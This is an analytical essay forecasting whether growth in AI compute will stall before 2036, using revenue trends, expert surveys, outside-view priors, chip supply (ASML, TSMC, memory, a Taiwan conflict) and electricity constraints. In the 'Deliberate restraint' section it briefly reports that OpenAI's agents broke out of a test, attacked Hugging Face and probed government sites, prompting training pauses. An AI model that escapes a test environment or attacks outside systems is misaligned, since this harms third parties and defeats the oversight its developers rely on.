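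If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown roughly linearly, by about $20 billion in annualised revenue every quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil chose a path between the two. He assumed that the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with each doubling of revenue, rather than halving as it does under linear growth, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. His median estimate put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away.

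His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but whose growth slowed tenfold after the dot-com boom. He also doesn't expect AI that automates its own development to prevent a slowdown. He thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, and that extra research effort would soon run short of real-world data and compute for experiments.

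So far, AI developers' revenue has not followed this pattern. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier AI companies' revenue grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, reaching about $100 billion a year. The table applies Erdil's method to that figure. The first doubling takes about five months, and each later doubling takes longer, by an amount that depends on how much the growth rate falls. The $10 trillion column uses 80,000 Hours' rough guess at how much revenue a system close to AGI would earn.

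| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Revenue reaches $10 trillion | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-2029 | Late 2029 |
| 15 per cent | Early 2031 | Mid-2032 |
| 30 per cent (Erdil) | End of 2035 | 2040 |
| 50 per cent (linear growth) | 2060s | After 2100 |

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30 per cent did not matter to his conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away, but at the growth rate of 2026 it matters a great deal. A fall of 15 per cent per doubling puts the date in the early 2030s, and even 30 per cent gives dates on either side of 2036. One year of faster growth may not last, and AI developers' income is a different measure from Nvidia's sales. But that income does not yet show the slowdown that Erdil could already see in Nvidia's accounts in 2025.

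Erdil's forecast also depends on compute more than it appears to. Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending on chips, so a slowdown in its revenue means a slowdown in spending on compute. He observes that AI revenue per H100-equivalent had stayed at around $10,000 a year since ChatGPT appeared, so the industry earned more by running more chips.

He also expects that AI able to do all remote work will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it. As a rough benchmark he uses the combined computing power of all human brains, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. If that total grew 2.5 times a year, it would pass the benchmark in mid-2033. If growth dropped to 1.5 times a year from 2031, it would not do so until the autumn of 2036. On this argument too, the chance of transformative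 AI by 2036 would depend largely on whether computing growth slows.

Erdil rejects the models in which AI research accelerates itself, but he still gave full automation of remote work about a 30 per cent chance within ten years. That is well above ten per cent, even though the milestone is more demanding than transformative AI.

### A stricter milestone

A forecast can also be lower because the event it predicts is harder to achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in April and May of that year. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The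 system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 per cent by the 25 per cent gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039. The survey has no figure for 2036, but spreading that 20 per cent evenly from 2026 gives about 15 per cent by the end of 2036, and assuming the yearly chance rises over time gives about 12 per cent. The chance of reaching even this very demanding milestone by 2036 is therefore probably slightly above ten per cent.

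The same experts were more confident about AI's effects. Another question used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their impact on society. On average, experts gave a 24 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would match a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that it would go beyond that, to a level comparable with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35 per cent chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, which would certainly count as TAI. For the chance by 2036 to be below ten per cent, more than 25 of those 35 percentage points would have to fall in the four years after 2036.

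These experts may also be too cautious. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success was 2030. By September 2026 the leading models managed about three hours. That is less than one and a half doublings short of eight, so they would get there in 2027 at either of METR's doubling times. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert, and none seemed especially reliable. The expert survey is stronger evidence that informed people have not agreed on a probability below ten per cent than it is for any exact number.

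A stricter definition of transformative AI brings the forecasts below ten per cent however fast compute grows, without any change to the models or their inputs. The forecasts fall because they are now for a different outcome, so the drop is not new evidence about transformative AI as first defined.

### Outside-view priors

One published forecast is below ten per cent even without a stall in computing growth. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone isolated since 1956 who is told each year only how much time, labour and compute has gone into AI research, and that AGI does not yet exist. His central estimate of the probability this person should give to AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent, and other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent.

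Laplace's rule, which assumes a 50 per cent chance of success in the very first year, gave 20 per cent by 2036. Davidson replaces that assumption with a chance of 1 in X, chosen by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. In the simplest version, after n failed years, the chance of success in the next k years is

P = k / (X + n + k − 1)

Setting X at 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson favours an X between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300 and 64 failures, the chance of success in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 4 per cent. With six more failures and ten years left, it is now about 2.6 per cent.

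Besides counting each year as a trial, Davidson counted trials by the growth of total research labour and of the compute used for the largest AI systems. The table gives his 2021 results for AGI by 2036, for a low, central and high chance of success on the first trial.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
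| A fixed percentage increase in research labour | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A fixed percentage increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting trials by compute raises the estimate because he expected compute to grow quickly, so a few years would contain many trials. Outside-view priors can therefore be below ten per cent while compute grows, but mainly for people who think growth in compute has little to do with success.

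Rejecting the compute models in favour of this approach means setting aside the information they use. Epoch AI explains that Cotra's report, unlike Davidson's, considers how AI works and which developments matter most. Davidson presents his result as a starting point to be updated on other evidence. That evidence now includes AI that solves open mathematical problems and completes software tasks lasting many hours. To raise the probability from 2.6 to ten per cent, this evidence would need to be only about four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not.

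The evidence seems at least that strong, although people who think AI will stay poor at messy work would disagree. Davidson adds that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it won't be built soon. An estimate below about 5 per cent would have to come mostly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years to build.

### Deliberate restraint

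Governments or companies could also decide to slow AI down. This is the clearest counterexample to the third premise because, like a stall, it is an event, and it can happen however many chips the world produces. If every developer stopped building more capable systems before any of them reached TAI, and did not resume until after 2036, all the forecasts would fall below ten per cent. A deliberate slowdown could also make TAI less likely before 2030, which a later stall cannot do.

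Most of the models leave out restraint on AI development by assumption, and none shows that it won't happen. 80,000 Hours gives its 70 per cent figure only for a world without a major pause. A forecaster could represent restraint by lowering the inputs for training compute and experiments, without changing the equations.

Events in 2026 showed that a leading company will stop some of its work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had then paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI said it would resume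 training once confident in additional safeguards.

Pauses like these are far too short and too narrow to bring a forecast for 2036 below ten per cent. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a forecaster with Davidson's median requirement would fall below that level only by expecting no more than about two and a half years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in the ten years to the end of 2036. With Barnett's lower requirement, the limit is about one year's worth. One company cannot impose such a slowdown on its competitors, so it would take an agreement or regulation that bound all the leading developers for most of a decade. 80,000 Hours thinks a severe regulatory crackdown could delay progress a lot but probably not prevent it forever, because the military and economic advantages of advanced AI would be so large.

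A pause in training would also lose some of its effect if chip production continued. If the world's stock of computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, developers who resumed after two years would have about six times as much to use and could make up part of the lost time. They couldn't catch up this way after a stall in chip supply, because no extra computing power would have built up. Restraint that lasted until 2036 would probably need limits on computing power as well as on training, and those limits would themselves cause a stall in computing growth.

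## Whether chip production will limit compute growth

Compute growth could also stall if manufacturers cannot increase their output of AI chips fast enough, even if no one chooses to restrain it. Chip output will very probably grow more slowly after 2030 than it does now. It is less clear that growth in output will fall to about 1.5 times a year, which would count as a stall, and stay there until 2036.

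### From lithography machine to finished chip

Production starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that the manufacturer later cuts into chips. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. Dylan Patel, head of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that each machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

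The machines go to chip plants, known as fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. A wafer in its 3-nanometre process (the name refers to a generation of technology) goes through lithography about 70 times, about 20 of them with EUV light.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. One stack transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge would transfer at most about 0.13 terabytes a second, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. The last step is advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely enough to work at these speeds. TSMC calls its main packaging method CoWoS.

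Patel estimates that it takes about three and a half EUV machines to produce a gigawatt of AI chips each year. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers, which together need about 2 million EUV exposures. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year. The three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre.

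### The one-time gain from a rising share

Three factors determine how much computing power manufacturers add each year:

computing power of new AI chips = leading-edge wafers × share used for AI × performance per wafer

The share of advanced chipmaking capacity used for AI chips has clearly risen severalfold since 2024. That year, Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use about 5 per cent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity, so it expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production before wafers did. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, AI chips used around half of the most advanced capacity, though this figure covers different processes from Epoch AI's.

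Once AI chips use half of the wafers, their share can double only once. Doubling over three years would add about 26 per cent a year to the growth of AI chip output. After that, output could grow only as fast as new fabs and better chips allow. Even one doubling is optimistic, because phones, personal computers and ordinary server processors need some of the same wafers.

TSMC's accounts are consistent with this picture but cannot confirm it. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that high-performance computing brought in 68 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21 per cent. High-performance computing includes more than AI, and its share of revenue may differ from its share of wafers.

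### The pessimistic case

The 80,000 Hours scenario in which compute grows by only about 50 per cent a year from 2029 assumes that ASML, even at full output, supplies only enough machines for the world to make 20 per cent more chips each year, and that chips improve by 30 per cent a year. The combined computing power of new chips would then grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, each year, which is roughly the threshold for a stall. Growth in the computing power of the total stock of chips would slow to that rate a few years later.

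The assumption about chip performance matters as much as the one about ASML. 80,000 Hours attributes the past 1.6-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency to two improvements of about 30 per cent each: faster processors, and processors better adapted to AI. The pessimistic case assumes that only one will continue. If both did, growth would slow, but output would still increase about 1.9-fold a year (1.2 × 1.6).

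Adaptation will probably contribute less in future, because much of the gain came from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's data show about a tenfold gain from moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits. Nvidia designed Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, so few bits are left to remove. Performance per chip can also overstate performance per wafer. Nvidia's B200 combines two pieces of silicon in one chip, and Rubin Ultra will combine four, so each chip uses more of a wafer.

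On the other hand, Patel reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times faster than the previous generation, Hopper, at 100 tokens a second. TSMC makes both on the same generation of its process, so the gain came from design and networking. The comparison is for serving models to users, and training may have gained much less. Still, the result makes 30 per cent a year look like a cautious estimate of growth in the useful work each chip could do.

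### Where the ASML figure comes from

80,000 Hours attributes the 20 per cent to remarks by Patel and says the figure agrees with the AI Futures Project's forecast in *AI 2040*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. Patel's own estimates are of the number of EUV machines. He estimates that ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and expects only slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300, so they would have about 700 by the end of 2030.

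On those numbers, the world's fleet of EUV machines grows by about 25 per cent in 2026, 21 per cent in 2028 and 16 per cent in 2030. If ASML then kept making 100 a year, growth would fall to 14 per cent in 2031 and 10 per cent in 2034. To keep the fleet growing at close to 20 per cent, ASML would have to double its yearly output between 2030 and 2033. The pessimistic case therefore already assumes considerable expansion after 2030.

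However, Patel's count leaves out improvements in the machines, which he says have more than doubled in capability since the early models. If the number of wafers each machine processed rose by 7 per cent a year, doubling in a decade, and the fleet grew by 14 per cent a year, the total processed would grow by about 22 per cent a year. Annual growth of 20 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate for the early 2030s if ASML stops expanding but its machines keep improving.

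Patel's count also lets us roughly check AI's share of the machines. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2 times a year, so they would add about 36 gigawatts in 2026. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, that would take about 126 machines, or 40 per cent of the fleet. If AI used all 700 machines in 2030, they could produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year, which means output in gigawatts would grow about 1.5 times a year from 2026. Epoch AI found that chips' computation per watt grew about 1.28 times a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, the total computing power of the chips made each year would roughly double annually until 2030, even with every EUV machine making AI chips.

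These forecasts are not independent. Europe 2031, which builds on the AI Futures Project's work, takes its figure of 700 machines from Patel, so an error in his count would affect several forecasts that seem to agree.

### What ASML and TSMC plan

ASML's latest results match Patel's figure for 2026. The company sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026), a rate of 68 a year.

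ASML's plans for later years look more ambitious than Patel expected. The company had already announced a 30 per cent increase in capacity for 2028 when its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still not meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more. International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) also reports early interest in orders for the end of the decade. If the 30 per cent applies to EUV machines and starts from Patel's figure of 80 for 2027, ASML would make 104 in 2028, two years ahead of his forecast. If output then rose by another 30 per cent in each of the next two years, the fleet would grow by about 27 per cent in 2030.

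The table shows how fast the computing power of new chips would grow in each case, once AI's share of wafers stops rising.

| Growth in wafers per year | What would produce it | If performance per wafer grows 1.3 times a year | If it grows 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 100 new machines in 2031, no faster than existing ones | 1.49 | 1.83 |
| 20% | The pessimistic case | 1.56 | 1.92 |
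| 27% | ASML's output rises 30% a year from 2028 | 1.65 | 2.03 |

Over this range, ASML's output affects the result less than chip performance does. Producing more machines changes the result by about 0.2 at most, while faster improvement in chips changes it by more than 0.3.

TSMC's spending is consistent with wafer growth of around 20 per cent a year. The company will invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* gives a consensus forecast of $75 billion for 2027 and a forecast of $90 billion from the bank UBS, about 21 and 45 per cent more than in 2026. Epoch AI found that TSMC's wafer capacity grew by 8 per cent a year while its investment grew by 15 per cent. At that ratio,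 the 2027 forecasts correspond to wafer growth of about 11 to 24 per cent a year, if investment keeps rising as quickly.

TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, instead of the usual four or five. It expects its yearly capacity at 2 nanometres, its newest process, to more than double in 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). Total leading-edge capacity will grow much more slowly, because the 2-nanometre process supplied only 8 per cent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and part of the new 3-nanometre capacity comes from converting 5-nanometre equipment.

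### Ways to raise output further

Manufacturers could get more from each wafer by raising yields, the share of products without defects. Packaging yields have little room to improve. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC's already exceed 98 per cent for its largest current packages. Bigger packages may help more. TSMC plans one for 2028 with about two and a half times the area of today's largest and room for up to 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Data moves much faster within a package than between packages, so the same processors could do more useful work. Packaging capacity is still short of demand, although TSMC expands it greatly every year. Intel's competing method, EMIB, could relieve that shortage, but it would not increase the supply of wafers.

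Samsung and Intel could build more leading-edge fabs, and Elon Musk has proposed one that would process a million wafers a month, far more than any existing fab, but all of these would still need ASML's machines. China is trying to build its own EUV machines, and Patel expects it to have some working by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass production in fabs. At that pace, China would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, too late to make much difference by 2036.

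Older fabs can make chips without EUV. Patel thinks companies might use these chips for AI if computing power became valuable enough, but the chips would cost more to run and lose further performance because a model would have to be spread over more of them.

3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically, could free some EUV machines because it would need far fewer EUV exposures for the same amount of memory. Memory makers hope to introduce it by the end of the decade or early in the next. Of the 2 million exposures in Patel's estimate for one gigawatt, 1.1 million are for 3-nanometre wafers and most of the rest are for memory. If 3D DRAM halved the other 0.9 million, the same machines could support up to 29 per cent more AI chips. Like AI's rising share of wafers, this would be a one-time gain.

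Much larger investment would matter more. 80,000 Hours points out that TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the last five years, and could spend far more if AI revenue reached trillions of dollars. EUV machines account for only about 2 per cent of the cost of the data centres whose chips they help make, so buyers could pay several times today's price for them.

More spending cannot very quickly increase the supply of EUV machines, though. Patel says ASML depends on more than ten thousand suppliers. One of them, Carl Zeiss, makes the mirrors that focus the light, probably with fewer than a thousand specialised employees. Patel also blames disbelief, since suppliers at each step in the chain plan for less growth than their customers want. Orders for 2029 and 2030 should reduce that problem, but caution remains. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that TSMC sees demand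 for AI chips far above supply, yet its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was planning prudently for 2027.

The case that the supply of EUV machines will limit compute growth is therefore strongest for 2028 to 2030 and weaker for the mid-2030s. Training staff and building factories takes longer than building a data centre, but suppliers that begin expanding in 2027 will have had years to do it by the mid-2030s.

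Even so, they could not preserve today's growth. If chip performance improved by 30 per cent a year, wafer output would have to grow 1.9 times a year to keep chip output growing 2.5 times a year. Starting from 700 machines, that would take about 650 new ones in 2031, more than six times the yearly output Patel expects. Doubling chip output each year is more realistic. If performance improved 1.6 times a year, doubling would require 25 per cent more wafers each year. That would take about 175 new machines in 2031, or fewer if the machines also became faster.

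### The memory shortage

Until about 2028, memory may be a tighter limit than EUV machines. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and then built hardly any new fabs, while AI models that reason at length needed more and more memory. Patel says the price of ordinary memory had risen from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12 by March 2026, and he expected it to double again. He estimates that memory makes up about 30 per cent of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026.

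A wafer yields only a quarter to a third as much HBM as ordinary memory, so each extra gigabyte for AI takes three or four from other products. Patel's firm expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be cheaper phones, which contain less memory, so the share of phone memory freed for AI would be smaller than the share of sales lost.

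Patel does not expect new fabs to add a meaningful amount of memory until late 2027 or 2028, because they take two years to build. Fouquet says ASML's largest customers expect demand for their products to exceed supply until at least the end of 2028, though this covers processors as well as memory. Memory makers are investing heavily to catch up, and ASML expects its sales to them to rise by about 75 per cent in 2026. If AI demand weakened as the new fabs opened, the shortage could turn into another glut.

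On either forecast, new memory fabs should be running before 2030. The shortage could reduce the number of chips available by then, but by itself it is unlikely to cause a stall in the 2030s. The longer-term problem is that memory makers also need EUV machines, so they will compete with TSMC for ASML's limited output. Memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026.

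### A conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could stop compute growth much more suddenly. 80,000 Hours thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's fabs and halt the supply of all AI chips. AI progress could continue for a while on the chips developers already had, but the world's compute stock would almost stop growing.

The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance of an invasion before 2030, or about 6 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. This is only a rough guide to the risk of a stall in 2031–2036, because the estimate dates from February 2025 and does not cover the years after 2030.

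80,000 Hours expects that a war would prompt an urgent effort to build fabs in the United States, which could restore supply within a couple of years. It notes that a war might also lead to huge investment in AI. A couple of years looks optimistic for a war around 2030. Taiwan accounted for 32 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. If it held a third of the world's 700 EUV machines in 2030, replacing them would take more than two years of ASML's entire output, before any growth. The new fabs would also need experienced staff, many of whom live in Taiwan.

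TSMC is slowly reducing this risk. Its second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and it plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan from 2028. But about 13 of the 20 or so fabs it is now building are in Taiwan, so a war in the early 2030s would still cut off much of the world's supply of AI chips.

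## Whether electricity supply will limit compute growth

Developers also need electricity to run and cool their chips, and by 2030 a single training run could draw as much power as several large power stations produce. A shortage could therefore slow compute growth even if chip production kept up. Only a severe and lasting shortage would stop growth, because new chips do more computation per watt every year.

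### From compute to gigawatts

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts. Supporting hardware, cooling and power distribution raise the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so one gigawatt (GW) can power roughly 590,000 H100s.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI calculated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that growth of four times a year would produce by 2030. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the computation per watt, and training runs to last three times as long:

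power = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Longer runs help only once, since a developer cannot keep extending them. In the long run, the growth of compute depends on two factors:

growth factor of compute = growth factor of power × growth factor of efficiency

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports that energy efficiency has improved by 26 per cent a year across machine-learning chips and by 40 per cent a year for the leading AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computation per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by about 43 per cent a year, which supports the higher figure.

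If efficiency keeps improving by 40 per cent a year, compute growth will slow to about 50 per cent a year or less only if power grows by 7 per cent a year or less. If efficiency improves by 26 per cent a year, the same slowdown will occur if power grows by 19 per cent a year or less.

### What Epoch AI expected by 2030

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become a constraint before chip production did. It expected a single site to supply 1 to 5 GW, enough for a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Several sites together could supply 2 to 45 GW, enough for a run of up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

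The range for several sites comes from forecasts of total supply. Epoch AI assumed that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW available for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 per cent of its share for one run, the run would have about 8 GW. The range around that figure is wide because growth rates and the starting capacity are uncertain.

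Epoch AI's study with EPRI estimated how much power developers would want, without modelling in detail whether they could get it. The power used by the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, and Epoch AI expected a factor of 2.2 to 2.9. Growth could speed up because many runs already lasted more than 100 days, and developers who want to adopt new methods quickly would have to add chips instead of training for longer. At those rates, the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. A 4 GW run might fit on one site, but a 16 GW run would need several.

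### The largest sites in late 2026

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add about 20 per cent at sites run by the largest cloud companies, so New Carlisle's total is roughly 1.2 GW, already within the range Epoch AI gave for 2030.

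Two more years at the recent pace would require a site with about 5.5 GW of computing hardware by November 2028. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2.3 GW when completed in the second quarter of 2028. If that remains the record, the doubling time will have lengthened from ten months to about sixteen. Epoch AI lists only projects already under construction, and the fastest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a larger site could still be built in time.

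A developer can also combine sites. By May 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had planned about 7 GW of its 10 GW target (Quartz, 2026). The planned 7 GW would be enough for the 6 GW run if OpenAI used nearly all of it for training.

Total supply has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. According to Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout*, American data centres of all kinds had 62.7 GW in operation in October 2026, compared with about 54 GW on Epoch AI's assumed path. The two counts may define capacity differently.

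Sustaining fourfold annual growth in training compute after 2030 would be much harder. By 2032, a training run would use 16 times as much compute as the 2030 run. Even with efficiency gains, it would need eight to ten times as much power, or about 50 to 60 GW. That is more than the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030, and nearly as much as all American data centres could draw in late 2026. Growth in training compute will therefore very likely slow by 2032, but it could fall well below fourfold a year without stopping.

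### Grid connections and gas turbines

Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but connecting it to the grid takes longer. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that new American power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a connection, that transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and that transformers could take two years to arrive.

*Powering AI*, by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the United States will be 30 to 55 GW short of generating capacity by 2030. The grid has about 40 GW to spare, and power companies have committed to build another 100 GW. But old coal and gas plants with 50 to 75 GW of capacity will probably close, and demand will grow by about 120 GW.

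The queue of data centres waiting for a grid connection overstates how much electricity they will need. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that requests from large new customers in Texas rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, more than five times the state's record demand. Developers apply at several sites for one project, and many developers have no customer. When a utility in Ohio began to charge for reserving capacity, its queue fell from 30 GW to 5.6 GW, according to McKinsey. Duplicate and speculative requests still do some harm, because grid planners cannot tell which requests in the queue need new lines.

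Gas turbines are a firmer limit. Customers worldwide ordered about 100 GW of them in 2025, up from 58 GW the year before, and large models now take more than five years to arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026 (ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*). That is more than six years of output, since the company can make about 20 GW a year. Customers who order a large turbine from it today will wait until 2031, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı*.

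Gas turbine manufacturers could build more factories, but they fear that demand will vanish. According to pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026), their share prices fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed used much less energy, and they have since preferred to increase output at their existing factories. But the research firm Wood Mackenzie expects waiting times to start falling by 2027 as new capacity opens. The turbine shortage will probably limit gas power until about 2031. Whether it lasts longer depends on orders and factory investment over the next few years.

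### Permits and local opposition

Texas shows how quickly a government can interrupt data-centre construction. Governor Greg Abbott in effect froze new grid connections for data centres in August 2026, then told the state's environmental agency in September to stop issuing permits for them. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, according to Kern (2026) in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. But by then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised another pause until the legislature passes new protections for residents.

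Texas accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the American data centre capacity due to open in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*. In July, New York halted the construction of large data centres for up to a year. After the November elections, nine states with 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Supporters of limits won at least 36 of 41 local votes on data centres.

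Opponents have also stopped individual data centre projects. In the third quarter of 2026, community opposition ended 16 projects with $64 billion of planned investment, up from seven projects a year earlier (McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments refused seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The Financial Times published a wider count from October, of at least 47 large American projects delayed, withdrawn or refused during the year (summarised by 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*). Some Stargate sites were among those with power and permit problems.

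### What developers can afford to pay

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that a developer who paid to build and run a new gas plant with carbon capture would spend up to $6,000 more per chip, or 20 per cent of the chip's price. It expected this figure to reach 40 per cent by 2030, because computation per dollar was growing faster than computation per watt.

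Epoch AI's calculation used a cost of about $900 per kilowatt for a new gas plant without carbon capture. By March 2026 the average price had risen to around $3,000, according to an EPRI analyst cited by The Vanguard USA. At that price, a one-gigawatt plant costs $3 billion. The data centre it supplies costs about $50 billion, so doubling the price of the plant would raise the total cost by only about 6 per cent.

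Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a data centre. At 8.7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the average Epoch AI gives for data centres, supplying one gigawatt for a year costs about $760 million. Construction costs $10 billion a year when spread over a five-year life. Tripling the price of electricity would therefore add about 14 per cent to the combined cost.

Leaving a site's chips without electricity for a year costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt, according to Nieboer's (2026) estimate for the energy research firm Enverus in *Election Aftershocks*. For a gigawatt, that is at least $8.4 billion, nearly three times the price of the gas plant.

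These sums show that price alone will not stop developers, but paying more may not produce new supply quickly. In the latest auction held by PJM, the largest American power market, generators promised about 6.8 GW less for 2028–29 than the grid needed, although the price reached its legal maximum. Only 525 MW of the promised capacity came from new plants and expansions. A developer who pays more may take power from others, and voters who fear higher bills then elect governors who promise to stop it. Paying more to get around a shortage of power plants can therefore make permits harder to obtain.

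### Ways around the grid

Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. In a McKinsey survey of power industry leaders, 65 per cent expected data centres to use on-site power, mostly from gas. Smaller turbines arrive in 18 to 36 months, and some builders have bought refurbished jet engines. However, on-site gas plants need air permits, and political opposition could still delay them. In the states where Cleanview expects pauses, planned data centres with 56 GW of capacity include such plants.

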